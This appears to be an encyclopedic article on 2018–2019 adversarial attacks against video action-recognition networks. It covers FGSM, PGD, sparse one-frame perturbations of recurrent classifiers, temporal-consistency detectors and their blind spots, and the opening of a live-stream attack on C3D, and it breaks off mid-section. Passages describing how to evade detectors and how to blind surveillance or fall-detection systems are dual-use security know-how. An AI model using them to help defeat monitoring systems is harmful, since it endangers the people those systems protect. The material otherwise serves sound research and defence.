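# Early adversarial attacks on video recognition models, 2018 to 2019

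## Adversarial examples and video classifiers before 2018

A video classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a short video clip and returns a label for what happens in it, such as "bowling" or "drumming". An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. The change is called a perturbation. For a video, it is an array with one value for each pixel, colour channel and frame, which the attacker adds to the original. Researchers worked on such attacks against image classifiers for more than four years before the first attacks on video classifiers appeared in 2018. There are several proposed explanations for the delay, including the amount of computation needed to calculate gradients across many frames. Researchers who developed the video attacks took their vocabulary and most of their mathematics from the image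 work.

Research on adversarial examples for neural networks began in December 2013 with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial examples" and found barely visible changes to images that made every network they tried misclassify them. In December 2014 *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, reduced an attack to a single gradient computation. In February 2016 Papernot, Jha and colleagues, in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, misled a network hosted by MetaMind, a commercial service, using a query attack, in which the attacker only submits inputs and reads the answers. In July 2016 Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed them with a phone and found that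 many still fooled the classifier. In October 2016 *Universal adversarial perturbations*, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, presented single perturbations that work on most images. In June 2017 Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used an iterated gradient method for both attack and defence. Two later papers introduced attacks that did not require the model's gradient. *ZOO*, in August 2017, estimated it from queries, and *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, in December 2017, used only the model's final decision.

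### Budgets, access and goals

Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for its correct label, $f(x)$ for the label that the model returns and $\delta$ for the perturbation. The attacker wants $f(x+\delta) \neq y$ while $\delta$ stays small. The perturbation budget is the largest size the attacker allows, and the literature mostly measures size in one of two ways:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

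An L-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$ lets each input value change by up to $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. An L2 budget limits the total size of the change, so the attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or all of them slightly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used an L-infinity budget of 10 and an L2 budget of 2,000 for their universal perturbations, with pixel values from 0 to 255. The average image in their test set had norms of about 250 and 50,000, so each budget was about 4% of the corresponding norm.

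Applying the same amount of change to each of 16 frames gives the same L-infinity norm as changing one frame, but four times the L2 norm, because L2 grows with the square root of the number of values. Comparing L2 figures for a video and an image therefore means little unless both are adjusted for input size. Neither norm measures how noticeable a change is to a viewer, and Mądry and colleagues, who used L-infinity throughout, left better measures of perceptual similarity to future research.

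Some attackers limit the size of the perturbation and do as much damage as possible within that limit. Others look for the smallest change that works, as Szegedy and colleagues did. Given a wrong label $l$, they minimised $\|\delta\|_2$ subject to $f(x+\delta)=l$, with all pixel values kept between 0 and 1. They could not solve this exactly for a neural network, so they approximated the solution with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, average distortions of around 0.06 per pixel reduced two of their networks to 0% accuracy. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% were still classified correctly, so the direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size.

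In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, or work through a substitute model. Each submission is a query, and the number of queries is the usual measure of an attack's efficiency. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, distinguish score-based attacks, which use the model's confidence values, from decision-based attacks, which use only the predicted label.

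The MetaMind attack is decision-based and uses a substitute network. Papernot and colleagues began with a very small set of inputs, queried the target for their labels and trained the substitute on the labelled inputs. They then shifted each input in the direction that changed the substitute's output fastest, queried the target again and retrained, repeating this for several rounds. The target misclassified 84.24% of the images produced by a white-box attack on the substitute. *ZOO* needed no substitute because it estimated the gradient from the target's outputs. It performed nearly as well as the best white-box attack of the time but took more iterations. The method in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* uses only labels and follows the boundary between adversarial and non-adversarial inputs by keeping or rejecting random steps.

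An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if $f(x+\delta)=t$ for a label $t$ chosen by the attacker. Success rates for the two are not comparable. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection that usually has 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack may only make the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and colleagues avoided such trivial successes by targeting the label the model rated least likely.

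All these attacks compute a new perturbation for each input, whereas a single universal perturbation fools the model on many different inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for a vector $v$ within the budget such that $f(x+v) \neq f(x)$ for most natural images. Their algorithm goes through a set of training images. Whenever the current $v$ fails to change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that pushes the image over the decision boundary, adds it to $v$ and shrinks the result back into the budget. With 10,000 training images and the L-infinity budget, $v$ changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 unseen images, depending on the network. This measure differs slightly from the fooling rate, the share of attacked inputs that a model misclassifies, because the original label may already have been wrong.

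An adversarial example transfers when it fools a model it was not computed for. Szegedy and colleagues observed this in 2013, with error rates on transferred examples ranging from 2% to 87.1% across pairs of different MNIST models. The universal perturbations transferred more consistently. One computed on VGG-19, an image network, fooled the five other architectures tested on 53.6% to 73.5% of images. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) showed that adversarial examples also transfer between different kinds of models, such as decision trees and support vector machines. With 800 label queries to each service, its attack made classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassify 96.19% and 88.94% of the adversarial examples, respectively. Papernot and colleagues attributed transfer to similar gradients, after observing that the gradients of their substitute models correlated with the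 target's.

### The fast gradient sign method and PGD

A network's loss $J(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly its output fits the label $y$, given the parameters $\theta$. Training changes $\theta$ to make the loss small. A white-box attacker holds $\theta$ fixed and changes $x$ to make the loss large. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for each input value, the direction and rate at which the loss responds to a small change in that value. The fast gradient sign method keeps the direction and discards the rate:

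$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Every value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly $\varepsilon$, up or down, so the attack uses the whole L-infinity budget in one step. If the loss were linear in $x$, no other perturbation within the budget could increase it more. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that one of their MNIST networks misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. This $\varepsilon$ is a quarter of the range from black to white, but people could still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white.

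Because real losses curve, a single long step can miss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short ones and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. For an L-infinity budget, this means clipping each value to within $\varepsilon$ of its original. A targeted version replaces $y$ with $t$ and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for the wrong label. Kurakin and colleagues had used the same scheme in 2016 as the "basic iterative method", starting from the clean image and moving each pixel by 1 out of 255 per step. Mądry and colleagues started from random points inside the budget. They ran PGD from 100,000 such points for each of five examples and found that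 the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they had evidence only from experiments on two sets of small images and no proof.

Kurakin and colleagues found that the stronger of two attacks survived printing and photographing less often. At $\varepsilon = 16$, the process undid 12.5% of the adversarial examples from the one-step method and 72.2% of those from the stronger, iterated attack, which targets the least likely label. They attributed this to the finer perturbations that iteration produces.

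Both formulas also apply when $x$ is a video clip. The gradient then has a value for every pixel of every frame, and each PGD step requires one backward pass through the whole video model.

### How a clip becomes a label

Video models usually take a clip, a fixed number of consecutive frames, rather than a whole recording. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019) write a clip as an array of size $N \times H \times W \times C$, for frames, height, width and channels, with three channels for red, green and blue. A 16-frame clip at 112 by 112 pixels holds 602,112 values, four times as many as one colour image at 224 by 224. A 64-frame clip at 224 by 224 holds 9,633,792. To classify a longer video, researchers usually classify several clips and average the predictions.

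The simplest way to use an image network on video is to run it on each frame and average the outputs, but this loses the order of the frames, so the model cannot distinguish opening a door from closing it. The CNN+RNN model keeps the order. A convolutional network (CNN) turns each frame into a list of features, and a recurrent network (RNN) processes these lists in order, updating an internal state that carries information forward. The version tested in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?* (Carreira and Zisserman, 2017) uses an LSTM, a common type of RNN with a built-in memory, and takes the label from the LSTM's output at the last frame.

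C3D, from Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks*, processes time and space in the same layers. An ordinary convolution slides a small filter over the height and width of an image. Applied to a stack of frames, it returns a single flat image, so the time dimension is lost after the first layer. C3D's filters span three frames and three by three pixels, and they slide along all three dimensions, so their output is a volume that still has a time dimension. The network has eight such layers, interleaved with five pooling layers that shrink the volume by keeping only the largest value in each small block. The first pooling layer keeps the number of frames unchanged and the other four halve it, so 16 frames become 8, then 4, 2 and 1. Two fully connected layers and a final layer of class probabilities follow.

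Two-stream models treat motion as a separate input. Simonyan and Zisserman introduced them in *Two-Stream Convolutional Networks for Action Recognition in Videos* (2014). According to *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Video Action Recognition* (2020), the idea is related to a hypothesis that the human visual cortex has one pathway for recognising objects and another for recognising motion. One network takes a single colour frame, and the other takes a stack of ten optical flow fields, each giving the horizontal and vertical movement of every pixel between two frames. A separate algorithm computes the flow fields beforehand. The model averages the two networks' predictions. On UCF-101, one of the datasets described below, Carreira and Zisserman measured 83.6% accuracy for the frame network, 85.6% for the flow network and 91.2% for the two combined.

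I3D, Carreira and Zisserman's own design, starts from a successful image network and "inflates" it by repeating each square filter's weights along the time axis to form a cube. This gives a deep video model a useful starting point, whereas C3D's designers had to train theirs from scratch. Carreira and Zisserman trained one I3D network on colour frames and another on optical flow and averaged their outputs, so the full model is also two-stream. Many later studies attack only the colour network. The table gives their 2017 comparison.

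| Model | Training input | Time covered | Parameters | Accuracy on Kinetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN+RNN (LSTM) | 25 frames | 5 s | 9 million | 63.3% |
| C3D (slightly modified) | 16 frames | 0.64 s | 79 million | 56.1% |
| Two-stream | 1 frame, 10 flow fields | 0.4 s | 12 million | 65.6% |
| Two-stream I3D | 64 frames, 64 flow fields | 2.56 s | 25 million | 74.2% |

C3D came last partly because the other three models started with ImageNet weights. When Carreira and Zisserman trained the LSTM model without those weights, its accuracy fell to 53.9%, below C3D's.

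Four datasets recur in the attack studies. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes the first as coarse-grained and the last as fine-grained.

- UCF-101 has 13,320 YouTube videos of 101 human actions, from biking to applying lipstick.
- HMDB-51 covers 51 classes of human action and is one of the older benchmarks, which typically hold on the order of 10,000 videos.
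- Kinetics-400 has 400 action classes and about 240,000 training videos of some ten seconds each, every one from a different YouTube video.
- Jester shows crowd workers making 27 hand gestures, such as sliding a hand left or right; Li and colleagues used 148,092 videos for training and 14,787 for testing.

### Does a longer input make an attack easier?

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the large number of input values, and a video has more of them than an image. Their argument needs only a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score, $w^\top x$. A perturbation $\eta$ changes the score by $w^\top \eta$. If an L-infinity limit allows each value to change by at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation that raises the score most is $\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, because every change then raises the score.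 With $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ even though the limit per value stays fixed.

Take one colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values between 0 and 1. Let every weight be 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative, and let the attacker change each value by 0.03, about 8 steps on the usual scale of 255. The score moves by

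$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times 0.03 \approx 45.$$

Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel and typically move the score by about 0.12. A classifier that takes sixteen frames, with the same weights for each, has 2,408,448 inputs, and changes whose signs match the weights move its score by about 722. By this estimate, a video classifier should be sixteen times easier to manipulate than an image classifier.

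But the sixteenfold gain depends on the classifier adding up its frames. If it averages them instead, each frame's weights shrink from 0.01 to 0.01/16, or 0.000625, and the movement becomes

$$2{,}408{,}448 \times 0.000625 \times 0.03 \approx 45,$$

the same as for one frame. Even in the summing model the gain is largely a matter of scale. Sixteen nearly identical frames also multiply the clean score by about sixteen, and with it the lead of the correct class that the attacker has to overcome.

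Video models often average over frames or clips. Two-stream models average over snapshots of the video, and Tran and colleagues averaged C3D's predictions over ten clips. I3D does something similar in its filters. Carreira and Zisserman inflate an image filter by repeating it $N$ times along the time axis and dividing its weights by $N$, so that a video made of one frozen frame produces the same response as the original image. A perturbation that is identical in every frame therefore has no more effect on the newly inflated network than it had on the image network, though later training on video can change the weights.

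An L2 budget makes the averaging classifier harder to attack than the single-frame one. The change of 0.03 per value in one frame has an L2 norm of about 11.6. A change with the same norm spread over sixteen frames moves the averaged score by about 11 instead of 45.

Deep networks are not linear, and Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that they behave linearly enough near a given input for the argument to apply. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning the input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each. If the explanation held, an image and its fast-gradient-sign counterpart should lie in the same region. They lay in different ones, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The fast gradient sign method still works, but multiplying $\varepsilon$,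 $m$ and $n$ is a poor guide to how much an attack will change a real video model's output.

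## March 2018: perturbing only a few frames of a recurrent video classifier

In March 2018, Wei, Zhu and Su published the first white-box attack on a video classifier, in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*. They attacked CNN+RNN models trained to recognise human actions. Perturbing every frame of a video takes a lot of computation, and they expected it would also make the attack easier to detect. They therefore aimed for temporal sparsity, changing some frames and leaving the others unchanged.

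A recurrent network seemed a good target for an attack on only a few frames, because a perturbation that corrupts the network's internal state in an early frame may also make it misclassify later, unperturbed frames. Wei and colleagues called this effect propagation. In their tests on 40-frame videos, perturbing 8 frames was enough to fool the model every time, and perturbing a single frame fooled it 59.7% of the time.

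### The objective

Write $X$ for the clean video, $E$ for the perturbation and $p$ for the probability that the model assigns to the correct label of $X+E$. The untargeted attack solves

$$\min_E \;\; \lambda \|E\|_{2,1} - \log(1-p).$$

The first term measures the size of the perturbation with the L2,1 norm, explained below. The second is large while the model still favours the correct label. The constant $\lambda$, which Wei and colleagues tuned on training videos, balances the two. Unlike PGD, the attack has no fixed limit on the perturbation's size, so a larger $\lambda$ gives smaller perturbations and more failed attacks.

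Wei and colleagues call their loss cross-entropy but write it as $\log(1-p)$, whereas the usual cross-entropy is $-\log p$. Either would push $p$, the model's probability for the correct label, towards 0. The term $-\log(1-p)$ falls from about 4.6 when $p$ is 0.99 to 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01, so once $p$ is small, the optimiser can reduce the loss further mainly by shrinking the perturbation. With the usual cross-entropy, the attacker would minimise $\log p$, which falls without limit as $p$ approaches 0, so the optimiser would keep lowering $p$ long after the label had changed.

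The two versions also have different slopes with respect to the raw score from which the network computes $p$. The slope is $p$ for $-\log(1-p)$ and $1-p$ for $\log p$. For a video that the model classifies correctly with 99% confidence, these are 0.99 and 0.01, so $-\log(1-p)$, which Wei and colleagues chose, gives a much stronger signal at the start of the attack.

For a targeted attack, Wei and colleagues replace $p$ with the probability $p_t$ of the chosen wrong label and minimise $\lambda\|E\|_{2,1} + \log(1-p_t)$. The slope here has size $p_t$, which is usually close to zero at first, so the same formula is poorly suited to starting a targeted attack. All the fooling rates they report are for untargeted attacks.

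### Why the L2,1 norm favours few frames

The L2,1 norm takes the ordinary L2 norm of each frame's perturbation $E_t$ and adds up the results over the $T$ frames:

$$\|E\|_{2,1} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \|E_t\|_2.$$

Suppose an attacker perturbs two frames, and the perturbations have L2 norms of 3 and 4. The L2,1 norm of the whole perturbation is 3 + 4 = 7, while its L2 norm is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$. If the attacker instead perturbs one frame with a norm of 5, both norms are 5. The two attacks have the same L2 norm, but the single-frame attack has an L2,1 norm that is lower by 2.

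The L2,1 and L2 norms differ most in how they treat small changes. If one frame already has a norm of 5, giving a second frame a norm of 0.1 raises the L2,1 norm by 0.1 but the L2 norm by only about 0.001. Changing every frame a little is therefore almost always worthwhile under L2, whereas under L2,1 the optimiser drops frames that contribute too little to justify the larger increase. Because the L2,1 norm has no defined slope where a frame's perturbation is exactly zero, Wei and colleagues started all values at 0.0001. They then used Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser.

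The norm does not let the attacker decide in advance how many frames to perturb. For this Wei and colleagues added a temporal mask $M$, an array with ones for the frames that the attacker may change and zeros for the rest. They also wrote a universal version, which averages the loss over $n$ training videos:

$$\min_E \;\; \lambda \|M \cdot E\|_{2,1} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the correct label for the $i$-th video after the attacker has added $M \cdot E$. If the mask leaves only one frame open, the sum in the L2,1 norm has a single term and equals the L2 norm. The sparsity of the one-frame attack, the best-known result of the study, therefore comes entirely from the mask.

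### Fooling rates on UCF-101

Wei and colleagues tested the attack on 40-frame videos from UCF-101, perturbing the first 40, 8, 4 or 1 frames.

| Perturbed frames | Clean frames | Fooling rate | Mean absolute perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0% | 100% | 0.0698 |
| 8 | 80% | 100% | 0.6145 |
| 4 | 90% | 91.8% | 1.0504 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 59.7% | 1.9319 |

They conclude that 8 is the smallest number of perturbed frames that gives a fooling rate of 100%, although they list no results for 5, 6 or 7 frames.

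Wei and colleagues measure visibility by the mean absolute perturbation per pixel, which is almost 28 times as large for one frame (1.93) as for forty (0.07). They do not specify whether this average includes clean frames, but it probably covers only the perturbed ones. If it included clean frames, the single perturbed frame would have to change by about 77 per pixel on the usual scale of 255. That would be obvious, yet they show examples of these frames and describe them as indistinguishable from the originals. If the average covers only perturbed frames, 1.93 is less than 1% of the scale, and fooling every video by perturbing 8 frames took more total change (8 × 0.61, or about 4.9) than by perturbing 40 (40 × 0.07, or about 2.8). Wei and colleagues judged visibility from example frames and did not test it on viewers.

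Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2019) published a revised version under the same title at AAAI, a large AI conference, with Sha Yuan as an additional author. The figures in the tables are unchanged. In 2018 they had claimed to be the first to explore adversarial examples in videos. In the revision they claim the first white-box attack, and they cite a 2017 attack that fooled a Google video service by inserting material into videos. They also tested perturbing randomly chosen frames instead of the first ones. This fooled the model in all four examples they show, but they give no fooling rate.

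### Transfer between models and between videos

If early perturbations affect later frames, an attacker can work on a shortened video. Wei and colleagues computed perturbations for the first 20 frames and put the altered frames back into the 40-frame original, which reduced computing time roughly in proportion. Here they used the L2 norm instead of the L2,1 norm, which would have concentrated the perturbation in a few of the 20 frames. They found that a perturbation concentrated this way carried over less well to the other 20 frames.

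With this set-up they measured how well perturbations transfer between four models. Three combine a CNN with a recurrent network: a vanilla RNN, an LSTM or a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM). The fourth has no recurrent layer and averages over the frames. Each row of the table gives the model used to compute the perturbations, and each column gives the model attacked.

| Computed on | Average pooling | Vanilla RNN | LSTM | GRU |
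|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling | 87.3% | 84.1% | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Vanilla RNN | 71.0% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| LSTM | 76.8% | 84.1% | 100% | 97.1% |
| GRU | 66.7% | 81.8% | 92.4% | 100% |

All the transferred attacks had fooling rates above 65%. The white-box results on the diagonal are the highest in every column but not in every row, though Wei and colleagues describe them as the highest. Perturbations computed on the pooling model fooled the LSTM and the GRU more often than they fooled the pooling model itself. Perturbations from other models fooled the LSTM and GRU at least 92.4% of the time and the vanilla RNN at most 84.1%. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to the longer memory of the LSTM and GRU, which helps a perturbation propagate.

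The paper does not report how many videos were tested. UCF-101 has more than 3,000 test videos, but the smallest samples that could produce the percentages in the four rows are 63, 62, 69 and 66 videos. Samples this small would be unlikely to fit every row if the real ones were in the thousands. With about 63 videos, each video changes the fooling rate by 1.6 percentage points, and a rate of 59.7% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The gaps of 20 points or more in the pooling column would probably hold in a larger test, but differences of a few points between recurrent models might not.

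The universal perturbation fooled the model on 100% of the training videos and 95.2% of the test videos. This is slightly above the range that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had measured for images, but they kept their perturbations within fixed size limits. Wei and colleagues do not report the size of theirs, and a larger perturbation would make a high fooling rate easier to reach.

### How much does the recurrent memory contribute?

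The white-box attack on the pooling model succeeded 87.3% of the time with half of the frames left clean. That model has no memory, so the perturbation cannot have spread from one frame to another. The recurrent models also average over frames, which makes it hard to separate the effect of averaging from that of spread through memory. In the revised version of the study, average pooling produces the final label. Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the attack to test a detector in *AdvIT*, and they describe this step in more detail. The LSTM gives each frame a score for every class, and the class with the highest average score becomes the video's label.

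Suppose that the correct class leads by 2 points in every clean frame and that the attacker gives a wrong class a lead of 6 points in 20 of the 40 frames. The average lead of the correct class is then

$$\frac{20 \times 2 - 20 \times 6}{40} = -2,$$

and the wrong class wins without any help from memory. Averaging alone could thus explain much of the transfer table, in which the attacker always had 20 frames to work with.

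That explanation is much less convincing for the one-frame attack. With the same numbers, the wrong class would need to lead by more than 78 points in the perturbed frame to outweigh the other 39 frames. Wei and colleagues also have more direct evidence that the perturbation propagates. They perturbed the first 8 frames of four example videos, and the network mislabeled most of the 32 clean frames that followed. The convolutional network processes each frame separately, so its features for the clean frames were unchanged, and the perturbation could have affected their labels only through the recurrent state. In one of the four videos, the last four frames regained their correct labels, so the effect can wear off.

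The distribution of the perturbation over time also suggests that its effect propagates between frames. When Wei and colleagues let the attack use all 40 frames, the perturbation shrank from the early frames to the late ones under both the L2 and L2,1 norms. In one example, in which the model mistook a crawling baby for a basketball player, the perturbation was almost zero over the last 20 frames. Propagation would produce this pattern because a change to the first frame can influence all 40 outputs, while a change to the last frame can influence only one. Early frames would not have this advantage in a model that weights all frames equally.

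Perturbations therefore do propagate in these recurrent networks, but how much this contributes to the fooling rates is unknown. The paper reports no attack on the pooling model with only 8, 4 or 1 perturbed frames. If the pooling model's fooling rate dropped much faster than the LSTM's in such a test, the difference would show how much the memory adds. The transfer table allows a rough comparison for 20 frames, where white-box attacks fooled the LSTM 100% of the time and the pooling model 87.3% of the time. Perturbations computed on the pooling model fooled the LSTM 96.8% of the time, so an attacker can benefit from the memory without planning to.

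One-frame attacks also work on models without recurrence. *Just One Moment* (2021) substantially reduced the accuracy of convolutional action recognition models by perturbing a single vulnerable frame, and attributed this weakness to the models' structure. In *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations*, Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2021) also perturbed one frame, but they searched for the most influential frame in each video instead of fixing it in advance. Their search uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new frame to try based on earlier trials. It took about 16 seconds, compared with about 200 for two other search methods. They slightly shifted the chosen frame's pixels as well as adding values to them, and reported higher fooling rates than earlier attacks. Other researchers have selected frames by saliency or by querying the model.

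### Are sparse perturbations harder to detect?

Wei and colleagues expected an attack on few frames to be hard to detect. But Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, argued that a pattern in only some frames looks unnatural, which makes it easier for human viewers and detectors designed for single images to spot. They spread their perturbation over all frames as a slight colour change that can pass for a change in lighting. In *Just One Moment*, the brevity of a one-frame attack is an advantage. At 25 or 30 frames per second, the frame is on screen for 40 or 33 milliseconds, too short for most viewers to notice.

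Neighbouring frames of an ordinary video are very similar, so a model should give them similar outputs. In 2019, two groups built detectors that rely on this regularity, and both groups tested their detectors on the attack by Wei and colleagues.

Xiao and colleagues use optical flow to estimate how the picture moved between an earlier frame and the frame being tested. They shift the earlier frame's pixels to match, producing a "pseudo frame" that should closely resemble the real one. They then run the model on both frames and treat the real one as adversarial if the outputs differ widely. For action recognition, they replace the whole sequence with pseudo frames and compare the LSTM's class scores across all frames with those for the original sequence. They convert each set of scores into a probability distribution and average the KL divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs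 from another, in both directions. This test keeps the recurrent connections intact, so propagation should make the attack easier to detect. If one perturbed frame alters the outputs for many later frames, replacing it will alter them all again.

Xiao and colleagues report that *AdvIT* detected more than 95% of adversarial frames, in 0.03 to 0.4 seconds, in experiments on semantic segmentation, human pose estimation, object detection and action recognition. They also considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the detector and tries to fool the model on the pseudo frames as well. They added random noise to the optical flow to make this harder. The detection rate stayed almost the same even when the attacker averaged over 30 samples of the noise at each step.

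Larger perturbations made adversarial frames somewhat harder to detect, which matters for sparse attacks because they change each affected frame more. For object detection, Xiao and colleagues measured the AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random adversarial frame as more suspicious than a random clean one. When the limit on the perturbation rose from 2 to 32 out of 255, the AUC fell from 98.3% to 83.5% with one earlier frame for comparison, but only to about 95% with five.

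Jia, Wei and Cao (2019), in *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency*, used a simpler test. Wei is the first author of the original attack. They cut the connections between the LSTM's time steps, so that the network labels each frame independently, and count a frame as an exception if its label differs from those of both its neighbours. The exception index is the share of such frames:

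$$\alpha = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{n=2}^{T} \big[\, f(n-1) \neq f(n) \;\wedge\; f(n+1) \neq f(n) \,\big],$$

where $f(n)$ is the label of frame $n$ and each bracket counts 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. They treat a video as clean if $\alpha$ is below 0.175, as sparsely attacked if it lies between 0.175 and 0.3, and as densely attacked, meaning in every frame, if it is 0.3 or more.

At the threshold of 0.175, the detector found 88% of the adversarial videos, and 68% of the videos it flagged were adversarial. These figures are hard to interpret because the test set cannot have contained the 500 clean and 1,000 adversarial videos that Jia and colleagues describe. For a lower threshold, 0.075, they report that the detector found 95% of the adversarial videos and that 58% of the flagged videos were adversarial. With the test set they describe, the detector would have found 950 adversarial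 videos, so even if it had also flagged all 500 clean ones, about 66% of the flagged videos would have been adversarial. If the two groups were equal in size, the detector flagged about 41% of clean videos at the threshold of 0.175, too many for practical use.

The detector can also miss very sparse attacks. With 40 frames and a threshold of 0.175, a video needs at least 7 exceptions to be flagged. The count starts at the second frame, so an attack on the first frame alone adds none, and an attack on the first four frames adds at most 3. An attack on the first eight can add 7, but only if the wrong label changes from each frame to the next. Unless the labels of the clean frames are also unstable, the detector would miss the one-frame and four-frame attacks in the UCF-101 results above. Jia and colleagues do not report how many frames they perturbed in their sparse videos.

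They also tried to repair attacked videos. Their temporal defence divides a perturbed frame into small patches and rebuilds each from the most similar patch of a nearby clean frame and a compressed record of the remaining difference. On videos attacked with the sparse method, this raised a CNN+LSTM model's accuracy from 31% to 64%, while accuracy on clean videos fell only from 78% to 76%. It did not improve C3D's accuracy of 59% under a dense attack, which left no clean frames to copy from. Applying an image-compression defence to every frame raised that accuracy to 73%. The combined system, which first detects the type of attack and then chooses a defence, raised accuracy on a mixture of clean and attacked videos from 26% to 48%.

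A year later, *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) pointed out that *AdvIT* can detect an attack but cannot recover the correct label, and that Jia and colleagues had tested their defence only in a black-box setting. An attacker who knew their rule could, for example, try to give all the perturbed frames the same wrong label. The rule counts a frame as an exception only if its label differs from those of both neighbouring frames, so a continuous block of eight frames with one wrong label would add no exceptions.

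### Sparse attacks and detectors in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly cite the 2018 attack as the start of a line of work that has since moved towards black-box attacks. According to *TenAd* (2025), methods that perturb only key frames get better results than those that perturb every frame. *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (2025) lists several successors, including one that selects key frames and key regions within them simultaneously and another that trains a network to generate sparse perturbations quickly. Researchers also still penalise whole groups of values when attacking image classifiers. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) does this in a white-box attack, with groups that lie within a single image.

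Some attackers now deliberately break the consistency between frames that the 2019 detectors rely on. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) describes an attack on video foundation models, large pretrained networks that others adapt to particular tasks. Part of its objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{TC} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(1-\cos(z_t, z_{t+1})\big),$$

where $z_t$ stands for the features that the model extracts from frame $t$ of the adversarial video. The value is high when neighbouring frames have dissimilar features. The purpose is to make the attack transfer better to models adapted from the original, but a detector that compares neighbouring frames should find such videos comparatively easy to recognise.

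*USAD* (2026) uses a statistical test to detect attacks. In one experiment, the attacker applied a sparse video attack to 65 UCF-101 videos of people applying eye make-up or practising archery. The detector then used a permutation test to compare 40 frames from an attacked video with 40 clean frames from the same class. The test repeatedly shuffles the frames between the two sets and checks whether the original sets differ more than the shuffled ones. *USAD* reports a strong signal and attributes it to small shifts that accumulate over many perturbed frames. That explanation would not apply to an attack on one frame in forty, and the method also needs clean examples of the right class. There is still little research on defending video models compared with attacking them, and *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) described research on video defences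 as limited in February 2026.

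## July 2018: one perturbation for a live video stream

Unlike Wei and colleagues, who mostly attacked recorded videos, someone who tampers with a live camera feed doesn't know the frames in advance or where the model's input will start. In July 2018, Li and colleagues, at the University of California, Riverside, and the US Army Research Laboratory, published an attack on C3D designed for live feeds. The attacker computes a 16-frame pattern beforehand and adds it to the video repeatedly. In their main test, C3D misclassified 84% of the clips showing one chosen action, while 87.52% of all other clips kept their correct labels. In February 2019, Li, Neupane and colleagues presented a revised version at NDSS, a computer security conference, as *Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*.

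They assume a white-box attacker who also has the training data and can alter the video on its way to the classifier by intercepting the stream or using malware. The attacker might want a shop's system to miss a theft, or a care home's system to miss a fall. Replaying old footage would be less practical because the attacker does not know when or where someone will fall, and so would have to replace the feed from every camera for long periods. Staff might then notice people in the footage who are not in the building, or weather that does not match.

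### Three obstacles on a live feed

A live classifier usually processes the stream through a sliding window. C3D takes 16 consecutive frames and returns a score for each class, then the window moves forward by a set number of frames, called the stride. The system smooths these scores over time and uses them to identify the action.

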